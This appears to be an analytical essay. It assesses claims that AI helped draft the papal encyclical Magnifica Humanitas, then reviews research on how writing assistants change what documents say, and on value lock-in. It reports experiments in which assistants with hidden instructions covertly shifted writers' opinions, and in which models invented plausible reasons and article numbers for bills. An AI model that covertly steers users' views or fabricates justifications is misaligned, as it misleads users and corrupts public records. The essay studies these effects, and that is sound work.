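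The word "genuinely" is better evidence. It appears nine times in *Magnifica Humanitas*, never in *Dilexit Nos*, which is about as long, and at most three times in any other encyclical Linch checked. Claude is known for overusing the word. Linch cites leaked instructions in which Anthropic told Claude to avoid it, and notes that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude contains it 33 times.

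A letter about AI might well discuss what is genuine and what is simulated, so Linch checked all nine uses. One is in a quotation from Benedict XVI and another is essential to its sentence. The other seven, such as the one in a call for policies that "genuinely promote more humane living conditions", have little to do with authenticity. If encyclicals of this length, drafted without AI, used the word three times on average, seven or more uses would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The real probability is probably higher, because writers tend to repeat words they have already used.

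Something probably changed in the Vatican's English. An AI assistant could have caused the change, but so could a new translator, or an existing one who had picked up the word from reading chatbot output. Benedict's "genuinely sustainable" shows that the Vatican's English already included the word in 2009.

Linch's third sign is the tricolon, a series of three parallel words or phrases, such as the letter's description of the Tower of Babel as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". Linch had Claude count tricolons in this letter and in seven older encyclicals. They were noticeably more common in Leo's letter, but they were also much more common in Benedict's texts than in Francis's, and Linch accepts that the result doesn't rule out normal human variation.

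One reader of the post, who was married to an Anglican minister for 14 years, replied that preachers and academics use tricolons all the time. Priests generally learn to structure a sermon at seminary, and this reader had noticed that Leo says "brothers and sisters" about three times in each homily. Linch had already thought it unlikely that the style was Leo's own, because popes don't write much of their encyclicals themselves. But many of the officials who draft for a pope are also priests, so their training could still explain the style.

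### What Pangram flagged

Linch's strongest evidence comes from Pangram, which labelled 11% of the first twenty paragraphs of the English text as AI. Its strongest flags were on paragraphs 7 and 8, which retell the biblical stories of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. In spot checks of later paragraphs, it rated some 40 to 100% AI and most 0%.

The first twenty paragraphs of each of the previous four encyclicals were classified as entirely human-written. So were older texts by Benedict XVI, John Paul II, Leo XIII and Leo XII, and the speech in which Leo XIV presented the letter.

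These controls are too few to rule out, on their own, that the flags are false positives. If Pangram flags none of 80 human-written paragraphs, its false positive rate on such writing could still be almost 4%. At that rate, it would flag two or more paragraphs in a set of twenty about 17% of the time, even if no drafter had used AI. The case for AI use therefore depends on much larger tests of Pangram on other kinds of writing, which found false positive rates far below 1%, and on the assumption that encyclicals aren't unusually hard for it to classify.

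One reader doubted even the clean results for the old encyclicals, because Pangram may have trained on them. Linch offered to test any ten documents the reader chose, which was fair but didn't settle the matter. The presentation speech is a better reply, because Leo gave it on the day the encyclical came out and no detector could have trained on it. However, it is only one text, and a speech is a different kind of text from an encyclical. The reader proposed testing obscure religious documents from before 2022, matched for language, formality and whether they are translations. Letters that a diocese never put online would work well.

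### Why the percentages disagree

Press reports gave very different figures for the same encyclical. Belshaw's *Using AI to write about the dangers of AI* quotes two from The Verge, one from its own test and one from a test by someone else. The Skeptic's *How can we tell authentic writing* (2026) gives a lower figure for the whole text but doesn't name the tester.

| Reported by | Text tested | Share that Pangram flagged |
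|---|---|---|
| Linch | first 20 paragraphs | 11% |
| The Verge | about 2,000 words | 46% |
| The Verge, from another person's test | first chapter, section by section | 62% |
| The Skeptic | the encyclical | 6% (4% AI-generated, 2% AI-assisted) |

Each percentage is a share of the text the tester pasted in, so the figures should differ if AI-like passages are concentrated in a few places. If the lowest figure is correct for the whole letter, Pangram flagged about 2,500 of the letter's 42,000 words. The Verge's sample alone contains about 920 of them, which leaves roughly 1,600 in the other 40,000 words, or 4%. That would mean The Verge tested an unusually suspicious passage, as a journalist checking a rumour might well do.

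The figure for the first chapter is harder to reconcile with the count for the whole letter. If the chapter is longer than about 4,100 words, 62% of it is more than the 2,500 words flagged in the whole letter, so the two figures can't both be right. The difference may come from cutting the chapter into sections, because Pangram's label for a sentence can depend on the text around it. The testers may also have used different versions of Pangram, or disagreed about whether to count "AI-assisted" text as AI.

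None of this justifies applying The Verge's 46% to the whole encyclical, as Source Library does when describing the claim it set out to test. That would mean more than 19,000 words of AI text, nearly eight times as many as The Skeptic's figure implies. According to Linch, the letter was too long for Pangram to process at once, so anyone calculating an overall figure has to split the text and explain how they split it.

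### Italian, English and the missing Latin

The simplest innocent explanation is that people wrote the encyclical in Italian and somebody used AI to translate it into English. Linch considers this very unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

One reason is that Pangram flagged more of the Italian version than of the English. For the first twenty paragraphs, the flagged Italian passages seemed to include all the flagged English ones and some others. If only the English translator had used AI, Pangram should not have flagged the Italian. Linch doesn't read Italian and at first knew of no tests of Pangram in that language. He later added a link to the Pisa study, in which Pangram flagged no human-written newspaper articles. Linch also gave Claude and ChatGPT a list of the suspicious features in the English, and both answered that the Italian had them too. That check is weak because neither chatbot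 is an independent expert and no Italian speaker confirmed their answers.

Linch also had Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude each translate an Italian excerpt from *Fratelli Tutti* into English, with web search switched off. Pangram rated all three translations as entirely human, so it doesn't necessarily flag AI translations of human text. But three translations of one excerpt are close to a single test, and Pangram's makers say it isn't intended for AI translations.

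The test also ran in only one direction. If some officials wrote in English and a colleague used AI to translate their sections into Italian, that could explain the extra flags in the Italian. To check this, Linch would need to machine-translate an older English text into Italian. Translation into Italian still wouldn't explain the flags in the English version.

Agreement between the two languages doesn't rule out every kind of error, either, because a passage's subject or rhetoric could cause Pangram to misclassify it in both.

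Nobody can check either version against an original, since the Vatican says there isn't one. Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas* records that the letter first appeared in eight languages, without Latin, after a change in the rules. Papal drafters don't work in Latin anyway, so its absence probably isn't suspicious, though some readers thought it was. Any Latin text that appears later will also be a translation, so running an AI detector on it would mostly test the translator's writing.

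If several officials each wrote a part in their own language, AI may have written some of the flagged passages and translated others. For example, one official could have drafted in Italian with an AI assistant, while another wrote in English without AI and then used machine translation.

### A second detector

Source Library also ran its own detector on every numbered paragraph, using Binoculars with two small open models on a laptop. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is, and lower scores suggest AI writing.

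Leo's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, looked much like Francis's *Dilexit Nos*. If you pick one paragraph at random from each, Leo's looks more machine-like 51% of the time in English and 55% in Italian, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither result was statistically significant. For comparison, Source Library also scored some of Leo's speeches and sixteen paragraphs that it had Claude write in the style of an encyclical. Claude's paragraphs averaged 0.947, *Magnifica Humanitas* 0.975, *Dilexit Nos* 0.979 and the speeches 0.987. This puts *Magnifica Humanitas* about 12% of the way from *Dilexit Nos* to Claude's paragraphs.

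Source Library reads this as a sign that the encyclical belongs with the human texts. But we would also see 12% if Claude had written about one paragraph in eight and people had written the rest, which is close to the 11% that Pangram flagged in the opening. That match is probably a coincidence, since the gap between the two encyclicals is small enough to be due to chance, but the result is hardly evidence against Linch.

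The other comparison has the same problem, because a Claude paragraph looked more machine-like than one from Leo's letter only about two thirds of the time. At that rate, replacing an eighth of a human-written encyclical with Claude's prose would raise the 50% to only about 52%. Source Library's test could not have distinguished that from no AI use. The result does count against the idea that Claude wrote most of the letter in its usual style. Source Library acknowledges that its small models are weak and that the result doesn't prove that no AI was involved.

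The two detectors also differ on which passages look machine-written. Binoculars gave its most machine-like scores to doctrinal paragraphs made up of quotations from earlier popes, a known weakness of detectors that rely on predictability. It gave some of its most human scores to the imagery of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem, the same stories that Pangram flagged most strongly in paragraphs 7 and 8. Pangram's better record makes its result for those two paragraphs more credible, but Binoculars does not confirm it.

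### Suspicion, feedback and drafting

Another objection concerns why the encyclical was tested. People run detectors on texts that already sound like a chatbot. A human author whose style resembles a chatbot's is more likely both to arouse suspicion and to be wrongly flagged, so the flag may add little to the suspicion that prompted the test.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI helped write one in five of the passages that readers find suspicious, and the detector flags 70% of the AI-assisted ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones, a flagged passage has a 95% chance of being AI-assisted. But if it wrongly flags 20% of them because they sound like a chatbot, the chance is only 47%.

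When a reader raised this point about a different essay, Linch replied that so much writing in 2026 involves AI that even a random sample would often be flagged. That may be true, but the objection is mainly about how often the detector errs on unusual human writers, not how common AI text is. A better defence in this case is that the first twenty paragraphs are an obvious place to start rather than a selection of the most suspicious ones, so this problem affects the 11% less than it may affect The Verge's 46%.

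Other readers accepted that AI had left traces but doubted that it had drafted anything. An official who writes a paragraph alone and then asks Claude for comments will get back suggested phrases with dashes and tricolons, and may accept a few. Linch thinks AI did much more than fix typos, lightly polish the text or help with translation, reasoning that one or two final passes wouldn't add so many tricolons. But that is a guess about how people use assistants, and a single request to make a paragraph more eloquent could add several.

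The post's title, a play on Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote", suggests a much stronger claim than Linch makes. Linch believes that people wrote most of the content, including the core theological and philosophical arguments, and that Leo probably didn't use AI and may not have known that others had.

Linch is also only moderately confident that the assistant was Claude. Apart from the word "genuinely", the main reason is that the prose sounds like Claude to Linch. Linch uses Claude more than any other AI at work, and so may recognise it more readily than its rivals. Linch adds that the letter never uses words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "tapestry". Their absence would have been stronger evidence in 2023, before ChatGPT stopped overusing "delve".

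The post's conclusion that the letter was written "in large part" by AI goes further than its evidence, since Pangram rated most of the paragraphs Linch tried as human. It is more likely than not that some wording in a few passages came from an assistant, mainly because Pangram very rarely flags human prose and it flagged this letter in two languages.

### The Vatican's reply and a certificate for another book

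The Skeptic writes that the Vatican insisted the first drafts were handwritten on paper, but quotes no official. Even if that is true, an assistant could still have been used later for typing, editing or translating. The Next Web's *To prove the anti-AI Pope's words were human, his camp used AI* reports that the Vatican never confirmed the claim of AI use. According to The Skeptic, the fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim unproven.

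In July 2026 Proudly Human (2026), an Australian company that certifies human-made work, announced that it had verified the pope's writings as human-authored. The certificate covers *Maps of Hope*, a collection of his speeches and writings on education and AI. It does not cover the encyclical, though some headlines seemed to settle the question of how that was written. CathNews reports that the company's founder, Alan Finkel, approached the Australian university that had compiled the book and offered to authenticate it. The pope's staff did not seek the certificate, although The Next Web's headline suggests they did.

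To get a certificate, authors sign a declaration that AI wrote neither the first draft nor any of the sentences. The company then runs the text through four or five detectors and averages the results. The declaration is more useful because it makes somebody answerable for the claim. Detectors differ so much in accuracy that averaging several can give a worse result than using the best one alone. The finding fits Linch's view that Leo's own speeches are free of AI, but it doesn't show whether the officials who worked on the encyclical used it.

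### Homilies

In February 2026, three months before the encyclical, Pope Leo told priests not to use AI to write their homilies, the sermons given at Mass, according to Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026). If officials used an assistant on the encyclical, they did something close to what he had told priests not to do, though an instruction about homilies doesn't obviously extend to Vatican drafting offices.

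Hidden AI use may do more harm to religious teaching than to a press release. Finkel told The Next Web that a congregation expects to hear the wisdom of the person giving the sermon. The Skeptic makes a related argument using the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes. We can treat someone as a fellow agent who is addressing us, and respond with gratitude or resentment, or we can treat them as an object to diagnose and manage. A reader who stops to wonder whether a chatbot wrote a passage has moved from the first attitude to the second, so even a false accusation can do some of the same damage as a true one.

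Homilies are much better suited to measurement than encyclicals, because priests preach every week and some parishes post the texts online. Researchers could estimate what share were AI-assisted before and after February 2026 to see whether the instruction had any effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share flagged as AI-assisted, they would need about 430 homilies from each period, each by a different priest. They would also need to compare Catholic homilies with sermons from churches that received no such instruction, since new models or better ways of disguising AI text could lower the flag rate everywhere.

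The same approach would work for other religious texts that scholars and clergy issue in large numbers, such as fatwas, which are Muslim jurists' opinions on questions of Islamic law. As with judgments, researchers would first have to remove quotations, mostly from scripture, and would need a separate baseline for each language and tradition. Homilies would be harder to study when a preacher posts only polished texts online, because the congregation may have heard something quite different.

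## Whether assistants change what a document says

If a Vatican official did use an assistant on parts of the encyclical, Catholics have more reason to care whether it changed the teaching than whether it added dashes. Detectors measure only wording, so the best evidence on changes in meaning comes from experiments that compare what people write with and without an assistant.

### Biased suggestions

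Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated that assistants can change what a document says, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

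Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation. The writers' own views moved less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

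Haste explains only part of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, opinions shifted by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant's suggestions opposed their own view, only 30% called them unbalanced.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions that favoured it. The opinions of those given suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than the control group's. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so new information can't be the whole explanation.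 The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion.

For the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. The opinions of people who received suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the change lasts.

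The researchers in all three experiments deliberately made the assistant one-sided, so the results show what a biased assistant can do but are little evidence of how biased ordinary assistants are. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which also used an opinionated assistant, suggests how the influence works. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already narrowed the ideas they considered. An official could agree with every sentence of a draft and still give different reasons from the ones they would have thought of alone.

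### Assistants without a planted bias

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistants in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's agreement rating, bullet points or finished paragraph. The writer could edit the AI version. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

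On 100-point scales, readers rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The average shift across 20 such scales was 10.5 points when the assistant worked only from the agreement rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a finished paragraph. Polishing therefore changes what readers think the writer believes, though less than drafting does. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI paragraphs to their own 63% of the time.

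Here too, a pop-up warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't lead writers to edit more. Instructing the assistant to preserve the writer's position reduced the added extremity from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the assistant write several versions and automatically picking the one predicted to distort least reduced it to 3.4 points, but writers then liked the AI text less.

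Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a shift towards neutrality instead. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users of the chatbot than in the control group. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

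The two findings may be compatible. The assistants in the British study were given the writer's position, whereas some of the heavy users may have entered the essay question without saying what they thought. If so, an assistant would tend to overstate a position that an official gives it and hedge when the official gives none.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three small models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps", but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

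To measure the overall change, the researchers converted each essay into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. The LLM revisions moved further from the originals than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. But these numbers also reflect style, so the distance doesn't show how many claims changed.

### Sameness in culture and argument

Suggestions can also make people from one culture write more like people from another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. A random subset in each country received short suggestions from GPT-4o.

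With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. The Indian texts moved closer to unaided American writing than the American texts did to unaided Indian writing. A classifier that predicted the writer's country from the emails alone was right for 83% of emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Since the emails weren't about food or festivals, most of that drop must reflect changes in style.

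The evidence on content is weaker. Indians writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those with AI suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The assistant always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but Indians chose it about as often without AI (12.5%) as with it (13.9%). Without AI, 54% of Indians (13 of 24) chose an Indian celebrity, compared with 44% (16 of 36) with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Agarwal and colleagues say the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

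A review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, links this sameness to how LLMs learn. Training to predict the next word favours common phrasing and views over rare ones. When researchers ask an LLM to speak for a particular group, it often gives an answer close to the group's average opinion. It can still offer a wider range of perspectives than any one person has, though possibly a narrower range than a real group. An assistant may therefore give one official more arguments to consider but reduce the total range of arguments across twenty ministries that all use it.

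Sourati and colleagues also worry that LLMs favour explicit, step-by-step reasoning over intuition and association. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, but it has some support from the essays on money and happiness, in which heavy chatbot users relied more on statistics and expert opinion than the control group did. That might improve a policy paper, unless it displaces the accounts of people who have to live under the policy.

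### What models argue when they draft

Researchers have usually measured the politics of LLMs with questionnaires, on which most models lean left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that their answers don't predict their choices on actual policies. When nine leading models voted on 48 Swiss referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. An assistant with that tendency could tilt a ministry's options paper towards leaving things as they are, though Barmettler didn't test how models draft documents.

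For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) prompted six models in Swedish to draft texts before Sweden's 2026 election. The prompts combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, including policy briefs, speeches and press releases. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50. No model wrote mostly texts opposing any proposal.

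The prompts help explain the absence of opposition. A "neutral" prompt could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already implies a side. When explicitly asked to argue against a proposal, the models did so at least 97% of the time.

The choice of model mattered on some issues. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), while the other five averaged about zero. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats overall, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Models tested with *IssueBench* (2025), the set of realistic writing requests on which the Swedish study is based, were closer to the opinions of US Democrats than to those of Republicans.

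The Swedish results are provisional because Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking by hand the labels an LLM gave the texts. They also pooled policy briefs with social media captions, so their figures don't show how the models behave on briefs alone.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) studied a task closer to official drafting. The researchers gave six models 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the explanatory memorandum that sets out the reasons for each. Another LLM scored how closely their versions matched the official memoranda, and the three best models averaged about 4.6 out of 5. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that bring national law into line with an EU directive. For bills with an unusual political background, they made up plausible reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to find the right kinds of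 argument but support them with less accurate details, such as invented article numbers.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that missing context is a greater danger to legislators than a consistent political lean. Fifteen bills are too few to settle that, and the models had to guess at reasons that an official would normally supply. But if a hurried official supplied only the bill, the public record could contain reasons that nobody in government held.

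### How content could shift in an official draft

An assistant can frame an issue before anyone has decided what to do about it. Someone who requests a paper on "how to reduce the cost of rural clinics" will get a different document from someone who asks how to keep the clinics open. If the request doesn't specify a framing, the model uses its default. The Swedish results suggest that clear instructions can largely override this default, so the risk of the model framing the issue is greatest while officials are still exploring it.

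Assistants can also change which considerations a document covers. An official who asks for the main arguments may get six and sensibly reject two, but never think of a seventh that the assistant left out. Revision can remove material too. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits to the student essays, the models cut pronoun use by 31 to 56% and often dropped anecdotes and examples. Official prose has fewer of these, but a consultation report that quotes tenants or patients could lose the quotations, which are its most informative part.

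Softening is harder to predict. Readers in the British study saw less anger, more optimism and more confidence in the AI versions. An assistant may therefore make the tone milder while making a claim firmer. In a regulation, replacing "must" with "should" can turn a duty into advice, even if it sounds like a change of tone.

Precedents are the route with the least evidence, because none of these experiments had people look up cases. Researchers could test this route by giving clerks the same legal question but different research tools, then comparing the cases they find and the conclusions they reach.

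The following example is invented. A benefits office drafts this paragraph:

> The office must not stop a claimant's payments over a missed appointment until a caseworker has spoken to the claimant. Last winter we stopped payments to 212 people who were in hospital. Calling everyone first will take staff time, and we accept that.

An official asks an assistant to make it clearer and more professional, and gets this:

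> Before suspending payments over a missed appointment, the office should make reasonable efforts to contact the claimant. Some vulnerable claimants had difficulties last winter. This approach will protect both claimants and public funds, and use staff time efficiently.

The first version requires a caseworker to reach the claimant, but under the second, two unanswered calls may be enough, so a patient in hospital could lose the payments again. The revision also omits the 212 patients, who were the reason for the rule. It adds the aim of "safeguarding public funds", which a later official could cite to justify stopping payments sooner. The office had accepted that the rule would take staff time, whereas the revision contains a promise of efficiency.

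The example has more changes in three sentences than most revisions would. A careful official would probably catch the first one, but it is easier to overlook that the patients are missing from the text.

### From lone writers to institutions

Most participants in the co-writing experiments wrote alone for small payments, with nothing at stake. Officials answer for their work and often know the subject well, which should make them harder to influence. Jakesch and colleagues chose their topic because few people have entrenched views on it, and participants who disagreed with the assistant still accepted fewer of its suggestions. A tax lawyer who has spent ten years on one exemption would probably notice if an assistant changed it, but a junior clerk with an unfamiliar case might not.

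Peer review gives some evidence of how assistants affect what experts write when they have a reputation to protect. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, one classified by Pangram as human-written and the other as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) The AI reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human reviews focused more on clarity.

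Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but not differences between reviewers. Those who break the conference's ban on AI-generated reviews may be more rushed or more lenient anyway. Still, the results give little reason to assume that professional standards remove the effect.

More people also review official drafts. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a changed duty, and they read independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as seeing only the revised version, the figure is closer to 50%. Review should therefore reduce the effect, but by less than it would if reviewers' errors were independent, and reviewers will catch an odd addition more easily than an omission. They may also read polished text less critically. In a later experiment by Röttger and colleagues,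 AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did.

Ministers and judges often settle the main position before anyone drafts the text. An assistant told to write up that position should keep it, because models usually follow explicit instructions. The assistant is more likely to change definitions, exceptions and supporting reasons, which the minister or judge may never have considered and which can decide individual cases later.

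The early experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, so they probably overstate the influence of ordinary ones. Their short length has the opposite effect, because participants wrote for only a few minutes, while officials may use the same assistant every week. If an assistant shifts many drafters' text slightly in the same direction, those shifts add up across a government, whereas the drafters' own quirks partly cancel out.

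To find out how much AI assistants change what documents say in practice, researchers would have to compare real drafts. They could randomly assign drafting jobs to officials working with or without an assistant, using the same instructions and source material. They would also need a group whose drafts are revised by a human editor, because human editing changes content too. Specialists who don't know which drafts involved AI would then list the duties, exceptions, reasons and precedents in each. Doing this before and after internal review would show which changes reviewers catch.

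If human editors altered a duty in 5% of documents and assistants did so in 10%, such a study would need about 430 documents in each group to detect the difference, as in the comparison of homilies. Few governments would allow random assignment for live legislation, but officials could redraft old consultation papers, and researchers could also compare the new drafts with the versions the government published.

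## How hidden influence could entrench values

If an assistant shifts many drafts slightly in the same direction, it may affect later drafts too, because AI developers train new models on published text. If the new models repeat the shift and officials accept it again, a preference that no institution chose could become hard to dislodge. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that people can hardly revise it later.

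### Lock-in and ordinary stability

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), comparing society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may cool and set. According to the LessWrong post *what is lock in*, he defines lock-in as one value system, or a group of them, taking control of part or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time. Much of his concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he writes that AGI systems could copy themselves freely and never age, so a ruling ideology could last as long as civilisation. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical reading on the blog Crooked Timber, treats two of his claims as contentious: that society is still fairly plastic and that values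 tend to harden over time.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Value lock-in* has a stricter definition, under which nobody can change the values any longer. This excludes rulers who could change their minds but never will, a case that MacAskill considers central in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might ever hold shrinks greatly, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that range.

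Values are locked in when hardly anyone still proposes an alternative, or when those who do have no realistic way to succeed. Durability alone isn't lock-in, because laws and creeds are supposed to last. The Nicene Creed is over sixteen centuries old, but anyone can read the arguments against it and join a church that rejects it. A constitution that requires a two-thirds vote to amend is hard to change because people decided it should be, and its opponents know which rule they oppose and how many votes they need.

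In one of MacAskill's examples, a dominant world power builds an AGI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that its successors haven't drifted. A drafting assistant has no such power, but a milder worry is that institutions using one could gradually narrow the values they consider without anyone deciding to.

### From draft to training data and back

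Suppose an official drafts a housing policy with an assistant that tends to treat housing as a question of supply, and this framing stays in the published text. Councils copy the policy, caseworkers apply it and journalists quote it, so some people start to think about housing in those terms. A developer then trains a new model on web pages that include the policy and the commentary on it. The developer also asks people to rate the model's answers, and some of those people have absorbed the framing. The next official gets the same framing from the new model, and is more willing to accept it after reading the earlier policy.

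The evidence is strongest for the first step. Co-writing experiments show that assistants can change what people write, and studies of parliaments have found AI text in a growing minority of documents. Nobody has tested how much of the change remains after an institution reviews the text.

Official documents guide what people do, but people can obey a rule without believing in it. A caseworker may apply a housing policy for years and still think it is wrong.

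Official texts are public and widely copied, so they very probably reach the training data, but they make up a tiny part of it. One ministry's policies are unlikely to change a model much by themselves. The effect would be larger if the policies' framing also appeared in news reports, textbooks and company documents written with the same assistants.

Experiments suggest that training on AI text narrows later models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites work by Shumailov and colleagues in which successive generations of models lost rare material and became less varied. It also cites a finding by Kirk and colleagues that training on human ratings makes a model's answers less varied and closer to what the raters agree on.

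Developers can also shorten the loop by removing people from it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers on giving AI systems human values, found that most of the papers never define values and rely on "preferences" instead. Researchers are also replacing human raters with AI-generated data and AI judges, which the review warns could close off other ways of contesting the values in a model. For example, an AI judge trained on similar text may not mark down the housing framing as a human rater who dislikes it could.

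### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The most direct study of such a loop concerns chatbots rather than official documents. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real chatbot use.

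In the mathematical model, one LLM and $N-1$ people estimate the same unknown quantity. Each round, every person makes a new measurement with some random error, sends the LLM their current estimate, and receives the LLM's combined estimate. The LLM gives each person's estimate a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the LLM's estimate a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means the estimate counts as much as the recipient's own.

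The people assume that the LLM's estimate is independent of theirs, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report the result to the LLM, and later count it again. With each further trip from the people to the LLM and back, the weight of an old measurement is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. False lock-in is certain if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

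Below this threshold, the echoes fade and everyone eventually finds the right answer. Above it, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Random errors in the first few measurements then outweigh all later measurements, and the group becomes very confident in a wrong answer.

With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 to pass the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. They add that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. This qualification matters a great deal, because if the LLM gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, so that together they counted as much as one trusted colleague, the condition would become $\lambda_2>1$, and people would have to trust the LLM more than themselves.

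The result also concerns a quantity with a true value, such as a temperature. Moral and political questions may have no agreed answer, so the proof doesn't directly show that a society would lock in bad values.

In their simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum. Each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1 Nano, which had read and summarised all their views. On all four topics, the views converged towards one end of the scale. On whether people should remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring from the Supreme Court, the average began near the middle and ended around 0.9 out of 1.

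Every participant was a copy of the same small LLM and was told how much to trust the authority, so the convergence may reflect how that model behaves more than how people do. The participants also never received new evidence. Qiu and colleagues want to add some, because a belief is locked in only if evidence can't change it.

The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly picked concepts are in the tree. Their main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

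Diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, however, the trend turned downward all three times the site switched to a newer version of either model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but the decline was statistically significant on only two of them, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07).

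Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Under the hypothesis, they occurred because the new versions had learned from more recent human data, but a version that refused more political requests might have the same effect. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer topics without holding a narrower range of views. The study suggests that model updates can change what people write to chatbots, but this is far from showing that values are becoming fixed.

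### A toy model of the loop

How much an AI model's starting view matters depends on how quickly people and AI models learn from the documents. A toy model with invented numbers shows why.

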